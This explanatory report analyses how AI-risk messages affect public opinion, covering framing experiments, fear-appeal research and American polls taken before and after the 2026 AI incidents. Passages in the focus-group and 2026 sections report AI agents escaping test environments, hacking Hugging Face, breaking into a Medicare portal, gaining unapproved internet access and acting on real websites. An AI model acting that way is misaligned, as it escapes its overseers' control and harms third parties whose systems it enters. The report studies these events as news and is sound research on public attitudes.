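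Competition between worries can also be one-sided. Marasco and colleagues (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analysed polls from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 with a model that biologists use for competing species and for predators and prey. Growing concern about the economy reduced concern about the environment 60.6% of the time, while growing concern about the environment raised concern about the economy 61.7% of the time. Marasco and colleagues picture a pyramid with economic worries at the base and the environment at the top, where almost any other worry can displace it.

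If AI worries behave in the same way, the critics may have the direction wrong. Worry about lost jobs would crowd out worry about extinction more easily than the reverse, so the people who care most about extinction would have the most to fear from a mixed message. This is only an analogy, and some of the competition between issues in the polls behind it arises because people could name no more than two. Hoes and Gilardi's regressions don't settle the direction either, because they estimate only the effect of existential headlines.

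### A script that starts with the present

The Engagious focus groups offer an example of a message that uses both framings. The firm tested its scripts in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The version it recommends has four stages:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
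2. **An emerging problem:** the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI itself becoming a threat to humanity.
4. **What government should do:** six specific measures, including safety tests.

Engagious chose this order because it expected listeners to trust a speaker who began with problems they already recognised. That trust would then help the speaker introduce a danger listeners found harder to believe.

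In the first round, starting with familiar problems did not make the script's warnings from AI executives convincing to conservatives, though liberals found them fairly convincing. Engagious reports that once the incident replaced those warnings, the future problems no longer seemed like fearmongering. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it.

They also started mentioning films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks this may be because the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. In this case, the films seem to have helped people picture a danger they had just accepted as real, although advocates often worry that such associations make people dismiss the risk.

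The conservatives' reaction to the executives partly resembles the distraction claim. Bender and Ball suspect that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products, and anyone who shares that suspicion has good reason to discount a warning from the person selling them. An incident is harder to dismiss as marketing, even though OpenAI was the first to report this one. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) used it and similar later cases to urge readers of The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Ball and Marcus knew about the same summer's events and were not persuaded, so an incident may be more persuasive to people who have never thought about the subject than to people who have already taken a side.

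The focus groups are weak evidence for all of this. Engagious doesn't report the size of the new script's effect or the number of participants. If each of the four groups had ten members, a round would have included twenty conservatives. Even if the firm had picked those twenty at random, the margin of error on any percentage would be about 22 points. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds and doesn't report trying the stages in a different order, so the groups can't show that starting with the present works better than starting with catastrophe.

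The purpose of the research also matters, because Engagious was looking for a good argument for safety rules. It sells message testing to clients who want to persuade people, and promises that they can proceed "knowing that your message will work". It did test an opposing, "techno-optimistic" script, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy or accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious itself describes that script's arguments as weak. A technology company with a large budget would write a better one, and would probably attack the safety script's account of the future, which is the easiest part to doubt.

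The catastrophe stage also has less room to increase support than the firm's enthusiasm suggests, since even first-round participants who didn't worry about catastrophe supported all six measures. The groups don't show how much support the incident added. Believing in the danger could still matter in other ways, such as by making people less willing to give up the rules when a company complains about their cost.

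### What would count against combining them

A better test would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read nothing, the second a text about present harms, the third a text about catastrophe, and the fourth a text of the same length that covered both. Suppose support for a safety law was 50% in the first group, 56% in the second and 54% in the third. If the two effects added up, support in the fourth group would be 60%, and a higher figure would mean the framings strengthened each other. At 56%, the combined text would do no better than the one about present harms. Support below 56% would mean the catastrophe part was driving people away, perhaps because it made the whole message less believable.

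Such a test would have to be large. With 1,000 people in each group, a true difference between 56% and 60% could easily look like chance, but 4,000 in each would probably be enough to detect it. Researchers would also need to report results for conservatives and liberals separately, since a message that raised support by five points among one and lowered it by five among the other would look harmless on average.

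A repeat of the fall in Study 2 would count against the view as well, especially if the fall grew as people read more about extinction. Researchers could check this by sending participants articles for several weeks, then asking them about bias, scams and lost jobs. They could also add a group that read only about present harms, and see whether concern about extinction fell.

None of these experiments would test the claim about institutions. To test it, someone would have to count how often legislators hold hearings on discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, and how much money foundations give to groups that work on them, before and after a surge of extinction warnings. A fall in these issues' share of hearings or funding would not be enough to show distraction, because the total may be growing. If there were twenty hearings on AI one year, ten about present harms, and fifty the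 next, fifteen about present harms, the share would drop from 50% to 30% even though present harms got five more hearings. A fall in the number of hearings or the amount of funding would be much stronger evidence, provided that nothing else, such as a change of government, explained it.

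## Whether greater concern becomes support for policy

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, most Americans already wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, although few worried much about AI. Extra worry may therefore add little support for policy, even though advocates of all these framings assume that people who worry more will want stricter policies.

Worry about AI isn't necessarily the reason worried people are more supportive of regulation. Someone who distrusts big companies may both worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, and frightening them further might not change which laws they want. A survey experiment can test whether the worry itself changes support. Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim only by measuring how people judged AI's harms, but several other teams have asked about policy, with mixed results.

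### A date for losing one's job

Campaigners often stress that a danger is close, hoping people will demand action sooner. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this idea on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly assigned groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. Each group read a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no date. Participants then rated their worry about job loss and said whether they supported a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

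Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their policy preferences. Making the forecast date earlier generally did not increase concern or policy support.

Press accounts differ on which forecast date worried people. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a release from Menon's university, UC Merced, first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* goes further, reporting that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

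The journal article's abstract reports no general increase in concern from shorter timelines, which contradicts the release's opening. The abstract is compatible with the detail about 2060, but that detail doesn't justify ScienceBlog's version. Suppose worry rose by five points among people who read about 2060 and by three among those who read about 2026, with a margin of error of four points on each. Only the rise for 2060 would be significant, but the two-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

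UC Merced reports that Menon and Zhang suspect people found the distant date more believable. That is plausible, because in March 2024 readers could see little sign at work that AI would take over within two years. But Menon and Zhang did not test how believable people found the forecasts.

The finding on policy doesn't rule out a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size and about half the respondents supported a policy, the margin of error on the difference in support between the control group and everyone else would be nearly five percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a seven-point rise in support but could easily have missed a three-point rise.

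The choice of policies may also explain the result. Many people have had opinions about welfare spending for years, and someone who becomes more worried about unemployment can still think a basic income costs too much. Compulsory safety tests for AI systems raise different questions, so worry might affect support for them differently.

### A politician's speech about AI

A much larger experiment did increase demand for government action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read nothing, while the others read one of three statements by an invented politician:

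- The pessimistic politician expected AI and automation to destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The balanced politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

Among people who read none of the statements, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and 45% said they were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

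| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

A rise of 6.7 points is large for a three-paragraph text, especially when most people already wanted intervention. The increase had disappeared when Battiston and colleagues surveyed some of the same people again about two months later.

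"Should politicians intervene?" is also a very general question. When people chose from a list of specific policies, all three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. That suggests worry did not cause the increases, because the optimistic statement raised support about as much as the pessimistic one. Reading any political statement about AI may have made people think the government should act. The exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement supported more than readers of the optimistic one did.

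The pessimistic statement also didn't increase demand by making people fear for their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to lose their job to AI or automation within five years, and found no significant differences between the groups. The readers seem to have been thinking about the economy as a whole, much as the Americans in the Clearer Thinking survey worried more about society than about themselves.

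The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true of the optimistic and balanced statements, which made people less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, so a campaigner who warns about AI needn't expect to lose supporters. But it didn't make more people willing to sign either, even though it persuaded more of them that politicians should act.

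### Articles that raised support for regulation

In another experiment, in May 2024, American researchers used two mock news articles of just over 400 words each. One described AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but described errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

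The negative article changed people's opinion of AI much more than it changed how important they thought regulation was. On seven-point scales, it lowered their rating of AI's future effects on society by 0.80 and their support for developing AI further by 0.67. It made federal regulation seem more important, but only by 0.21. The positive article improved people's opinion of AI without making regulation seem any less important.

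These scales measure different things, so the comparison between 0.80 and 0.21 is rough. If most people already considered regulation very important, the rating had little room to rise. The effect on regulation may also be slightly wrong because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it probably kept more of its careless respondents, who may have had different views on regulation.

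For an MSc dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna tested three articles that focused on the end of humanity, unlike the politician's statements and the earlier articles. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it escaped human control. One was frightening and discussed only the risks, one was hopeful and emphasised efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of the articles or to be in a control group, and described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum.

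The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. This greater concern did not translate directly into greater support for regulation. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not significant. The hopeful article had the highest average, but without a significant difference, this doesn't justify the claim in an automated summary under the forum post that hope creates greater support for regulation.

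Support for a six-month pause in some AI development did rise with fear. The frightening article raised support most, and people who felt hopeful after reading were less likely to support a pause. This makes sense, because a pause appeals mainly to people who think the danger is urgent, while someone who expects AI to turn out well can still want an agency to check it.

Johanna also examined what might explain support for regulation. Support was higher among people who felt more afraid, thought regulation would be effective, or found the article credible. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but seems to have made up for it by making regulation seem more effective and by being more credible. This part of the analysis is the least secure because only the articles were randomly assigned. People who already favoured regulation may have been more likely to call it effective. Johanna also warns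 that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and with one article per emotion, any other difference between the texts could have affected the results.

### Whether people believe in the remedy

The idea that people respond to a threat only if they believe in a remedy comes from research on fear appeals, which are messages, mostly about health, that try to persuade by describing a danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the best-known theory, the extended parallel process model. According to this model, people who feel threatened also judge whether they can do anything about the threat, based on response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry it out.

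A smoker who fears lung cancer, thinks quitting would help and feels able to quit will probably try. In the model, this is danger control. A smoker who is just as afraid but thinks the damage is already done may turn to fear control, which means reducing the fear instead of the danger, for example by changing the channel when a warning comes on or deciding that doctors exaggerate.

For AI, the recommended action is usually a law. A listener who believes AI could kill everyone may demand safety tests if she thinks they would catch a dangerous system. But if she thinks companies would cheat, or that another country would build the same system anyway, the model predicts that a more frightening message will make her avoid the subject.

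In the strong version of the theory, a frightening message that offers no remedy makes people less willing to act than if they had never heard it. In the weak version, the message still works, but less well than one that offers a remedy. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested both versions in a meta-analysis, which statistically combined results from 127 articles covering 27,372 people.

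On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the results followed a bell curve, a person who saw the fear appeal would score higher than someone in the comparison group about 58% of the time. Messages with a statement about efficacy worked better, as the weak version predicts. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when the message had no such statement.

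They also tested several predictions from terror management theory, including whether mentioning death makes a fear appeal more or less effective depending on the behaviour it recommends. None of these predictions held, although 89 of the 248 samples involved messages that mentioned death. This is further evidence against the idea that extinction warnings fail because people can't bear to think about dying.

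*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) concluded that messages change behaviour most when they combine strong fear with a strong case for the remedy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), which covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, separated the belief that a remedy works from the belief that one can carry it out, as earlier research had rarely done. Messages that assured people the remedy worked had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it worked. Assuring people that they could carry it out made no significant difference.

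The evidence suggests that campaigners should explain why a proposed law would reduce the danger, not just assure supporters that writing to a politician is easy. However, most of this evidence comes from comparing different studies, and messages that included a remedy may also have been better in other ways. The researchers themselves varied what the message promised in only 19 comparisons.

How well the results apply to politics is also uncertain. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed were about health, where the person who acts is usually the person who benefits. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, but one citizen's support for a law has almost no effect unless many others support it too. Environmental messages are probably more similar to messages about AI, and their average effect across 11 comparisons was only 0.06 standard deviations.

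Even so, the theory may explain why the results on jobs differed. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, whereas Menon and Zhang presented forecasts. The promise may have persuaded people that intervention would help. But the experiments also asked different questions, so researchers would need to compare the same speech with and without the promise to learn whether it mattered.

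### Warnings that weaken faith in safety tests

A warning can also reduce people's confidence in the remedy. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were human affects how people see it. The study also tested whether a single reading session could change people's views at all, by giving 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One excerpt compared AI with nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures.

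After reading, people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be with and without an effect. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions of AI's effect on society had changed as if they hadn't, and about 37 times as likely in the case of confidence in safety testing.

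The results were inconclusive on whether people had become more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising because they had read a text about catastrophe. The evidence favoured little or no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers. Hou and colleagues did not ask about support for any policy.

The drop in confidence could be a problem for campaigners who want compulsory safety tests. If they convince people that nobody understands or can control advanced AI, those people may reasonably ask what a test would achieve. Campaigners could avoid this by explaining what the test would look for and who would block the release of a system that failed. Following Soares's advice to match an extreme warning with a strong demand could also work, but only if people believe that governments could enforce the demand.

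However, the finding needs confirmation. Hou and colleagues asked people the same question about AI's effect on society before and after reading, but they asked different questions about safety testing each time, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions described harder tasks for a test, confidence would have fallen even if the articles had no effect.

### When someone argues back

In most of these experiments, people read only one side of the argument. A real campaign for AI laws would face opponents who question both the danger and the remedy. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans that give some idea of what might happen in such a campaign. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away most of its power, then read one argument and estimated it again.

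In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered their estimate had called the argument fairly compelling, which confused the pollsters at first. When they removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

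A short list of objections therefore seems to have reversed the effect of an argument. But AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the objections or not, and the first poll was very small. The polls also asked about the probability of disaster, so they can't show whether counterarguments reduce support for laws.

The main poll also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Although this is no reason to expect extinction, people found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. But it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger. Tests like Seismic's rank messages by how compelling people find them, so they may not identify the messages that raise those estimates most.

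The argument that experts take the danger seriously raised participants' estimates of extinction risk the least. A commenter suggested that it would have reassured many of them, because it gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while participants had started with a median estimate of 11%.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections in a conversation with him. For example, Kestin asked whether AI systems trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. Even after hearing the objections, 29 of the 89 people who answered both surveys raised their estimate of existential risk from AI, while six lowered it.

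The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges that were 20 points wide in the middle of the scale, so a fairly small shift in their answers could move the median by a whole range. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

This audience was very different from the general public, since its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and nearly all of them already agreed with Soares about priorities. There was no control group, and people who had just heard him speak may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares could also reply to each objection, whereas the objections in the AI Impacts poll went unanswered. If that explains the difference, campaigners should answer the main objections to their message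 before opponents raise them.

### From saying yes to signing

People who say they support a policy may still do nothing about it. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents three real Change.org petitions, which matched the pessimistic, optimistic and balanced statements. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one. At the end of the survey, they received a link to the petition they had chosen, but only about 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

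The polling company did not allow a link at the moment people agreed to sign, so some may have changed their minds during the remaining questions. Others may have disliked giving their name on a public website after an anonymous survey. Campaigners face similar difficulties, so the 3% is probably a better guide to what they can expect than the 43%.

Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the United States would produce 6.8 million signatures. That figure may be too optimistic, because every American would have to take a survey about AI and then receive a link.

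The people who signed were also more moderate than those who only said they would. In the group that read no statement, willing signers divided fairly evenly between the pessimistic and balanced petitions. Of the actual signatures, 52% were for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so it is unknown whether the pessimistic statement led more people to sign.

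Research on vaccination has a similar gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, concludes that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccine, than for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising. A frightening message about AI may therefore work better for collecting signatures than for recruiting volunteers to attend meetings for a year.

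Worried people may also act in ways that don't involve policy. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, could test this. Its planned measures include support for AI regulation, support for redistribution and whether people opt in to improving their skills.

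The final table brings together what each team tested and found, with *d* for the difference between groups in standard deviations.

| Study | Treatment | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang, 2,440 Americans | Forecast of job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Concern about unemployment | Rose when the three groups were pooled |
| | | Support for basic income, limits on automation, retraining | No change |
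| Battiston and colleagues, 11,418 people in three countries | Pessimistic political statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | +6.7 points |
| | | Willingness to sign a petition | No significant change |
| Mock news articles, about 3,000 Americans | Article on AI's harms | View of AI's future effects, 1–7 | −0.80 |
| | | Importance of federal regulation, 1–7 | +0.21 |
| Johanna, 1,200 Americans | Frightening, hopeful or mixed article on catastrophe | Perceived existential risk | Highest after the frightening article |
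| | | Support for a regulatory agency | Rose after all three, with no significant difference between them |
| | | Support for a six-month pause | Highest after the frightening article |
| Hou and colleagues, 97 Americans | Excerpts about catastrophic risks | View of AI's effect on society; confidence in safety testing | Both fell |
| AI Impacts, about 570 Americans | One argument with counterarguments | Estimated chance of catastrophe | 21 of 40 people lowered it, 7 raised it |
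| | One argument without counterarguments | Estimated chance of catastrophe | About +1.3 points on average |
| Kestin and Soares, 89 people at Harvard | Talk and discussion, no control group | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| | | Agreement that the risk is a global priority | Rose from 93% to 96% |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, 27,372 people | Fear appeals on many subjects | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | *d* = 0.29 |
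| Bigsby and Albarracín, 19,736 people | Fear appeals that assured people the remedy works | Intentions and behaviour | *d* = 0.35, against 0.18 without the assurance |

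## What American opinion did after the AI incidents of 2026

Participants in those experiments mostly read about dangers that lay ahead. In the summer of 2026, Americans could read about AI systems that had already escaped their developers' control, and many Americans were also worried about jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Before that summer, The Argument, an American magazine, had suggested that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. For example, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but they did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers were already most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the magazine's polling, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to the public.

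The events of 2026 are the closest thing we have to a test of that idea, but there is no control group because all Americans lived through the same events that summer. The best substitute is a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the summer.

### Incidents, warnings and slower worries

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one model gained limited internet access. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended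 actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies.

People inside the industry gave warnings during the same weeks. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a researcher who left Anthropic in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

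Americans also worried about slower, more familiar harms. In a June poll covered in London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*, half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could eventually lose a job to AI. Data centres became an issue in major races before the midterm elections of 3 November. In a February poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

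### What people told pollsters that autumn

In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two-thirds thought the chance was at least "moderate". According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket*, about a third chose "moderate", 20% thought the risk was seriously high, 17% thought it was almost certain, and 22% thought there was very little risk or none. The question was about likelihood, so "terrified" in Landymore's headline goes further than the poll. People who chose "moderate" could also have had very different probabilities in mind.

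Of the 1,277 adults Reuters/Ipsos surveyed from 17 to 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. A CBS News poll from the same week, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The highest figure for existential fear comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even after a summer of stories about escaped agents, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents were asked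 to choose between the two, so many of the 52% may have been worried about autonomous agents as well.

On 8 October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

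The near tie between control and jobs doesn't favour either framing, and the same person can have both worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. He then brought up *Terminator* and added that he could do nothing to control where AI was heading.

### How the wording changes the numbers

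Differences in question wording can make fear appear to have soared since earlier polls. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how worried they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned, 27 points below Quinnipiac's figure. Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to, because AI could "potentially threaten" human survival without ending the human race. When YouGov asked in March 2026 whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% said they were.

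The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% of people thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey, described in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39% thought AI did more harm than good. That survey let people say AI did equal amounts of both, and 52% did. It also asked about AI in general, not about people's daily lives.

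Comparing different pollsters' results on the speed of AI development can easily mislead. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was 59% in a Fox News poll in January, 71% in a May poll by The Economist and YouGov (2026), and 64% in the Associated Press poll published in October. The three pollsters used different methods and wording, so neither the five-point rise from the January poll to the October one nor the seven-point fall from the May poll measures a change in opinion.

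### Questions asked more than once

Our World in Data noted in April 2026 that long-running, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. Two pollsters did ask the same question before and after the summer of 2026. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and found little change. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March.

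The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three percentage points, and if the August poll surveyed about as many people, the margin on the difference between them is about four. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven, but a jump of ten points between those two months is unlikely.

Other repeated surveys help to date the changes, although some ended before the most publicised events. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a question that the Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021. Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ran from 22 to 28 June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one that ended on 19 July, about a month before OpenAI announced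 its first pause. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) gives Gallup's annual figures on workers' fears. YouGov's September article *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about human extinction with its level in 2023.

| What people said | Earlier result | Later result | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | +2 |
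| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 | +7 |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9%, Feb–March 2026 | 39.5%, June–July 2026 | −2.4 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 48.9%, Feb–March 2026 | 60.6%, June–July 2026 | +11.8 |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | +8 |
| Technology could make their job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 | +7 |
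| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, liberals) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 | +19 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, conservatives) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 | −1 |

The clearest change within 2026 was a rise in opposition to local data centres. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from 6.9 to 16.6 points, so chance is a poor explanation. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, and opposition among them rose by 12.5 points, which makes it unlikely that the second survey just included more opponents. The expectations of those interviewed twice about AI's overall impact on the country hardly changed.

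Over a longer period, 2026 looks less unusual. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Bentley-Gallup's 39% is a sharp rise from 2025 but almost the same as its 40% in 2023. General concern about AI had therefore reached roughly its present level three years before the Hugging Face incident.

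The incidents may still have had an effect. Most of the repeated questions are about AI in general, and someone who already disliked AI because of its effect on jobs would give the same answer after learning that an agent had escaped. YouGov's question about the end of humanity is the most relevant, but the two results in the table are three years apart. Liberals' concern could have risen at any time in those years, and conservatives' concern could have fallen and then recovered over the summer without changing either figure.

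### Whether AI became a national priority

Concern about AI is widespread, but few people consider it the country's most important problem. Gallup (2026) asks about this every month, and people answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. From January to July, fewer than 0.5% named "advancement of computers/technology" in every month except April, when 1% did. In July, that was fewer than six of the 1,200 adults polled. The government and poor leadership came first with 28%.

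Technology was at 1% in Gallup's next two polls. That might be the start of a rise, but it was also at 1% in April and had fallen below that by May, and in a poll of this size 1% is only about a dozen people.

The measure is also demanding. War in the Middle East reached 8% in April and had fallen to 3% by July. Healthcare was at 4% in July, yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that it was among the top issues when Gallup asked voters about their midterm priorities. An issue can influence votes without being the first problem that comes to mind. Gallup's categories may also hide some concern about AI, because someone who says "jobs" while thinking of AI would probably count under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment in July, so there can't have been many such people.

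AI did not top voters' priorities either. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list on 29 October. Earlier that month, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation, the leading issue for four years, had become more important to people than ever. The incidents might have raised AI's rank further in a year without a war and rising prices.

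The Public First survey of 15 countries appears to contradict this, since just over a third of people ranked AI development among their top concerns. But it asked about the next five years, while Gallup asks about the problems facing the United States today. Many people may expect AI to become a major problem without considering it one yet.

### Which explanations fit

Opposition to data centres and fears about jobs grew in answers to questions whose wording stayed the same, so something other than wording must have caused the growth. Wording can still explain much of the difference between one pollster's figures and another's.

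Fear for jobs was high before the incidents became widely known, so the warnings of September did not cause it. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, about the same as in September 2025. In March, 70% gave a similar answer in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Pew's figure had also risen from 64% to 71% by the end of June.

Job fears may also explain why young adults have become more negative about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of this age group who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. These figures are consistent with job fears, since people starting their careers have a lot to lose. But young people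 also worry about creativity and relationships, so the figures don't prove that job fears caused the change.

The polls cannot separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings. The people who gave the warnings were partly reacting to the same technical developments, and news reports covered both together. The warnings may have helped the incidents reach a wider audience. In mid-August, most people in the Engagious focus groups had still not heard of the Hugging Face incident. A month later, 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and stricter oversight. But the focus groups were small, and knowing about a call for a slowdown is different from knowing about the incident.

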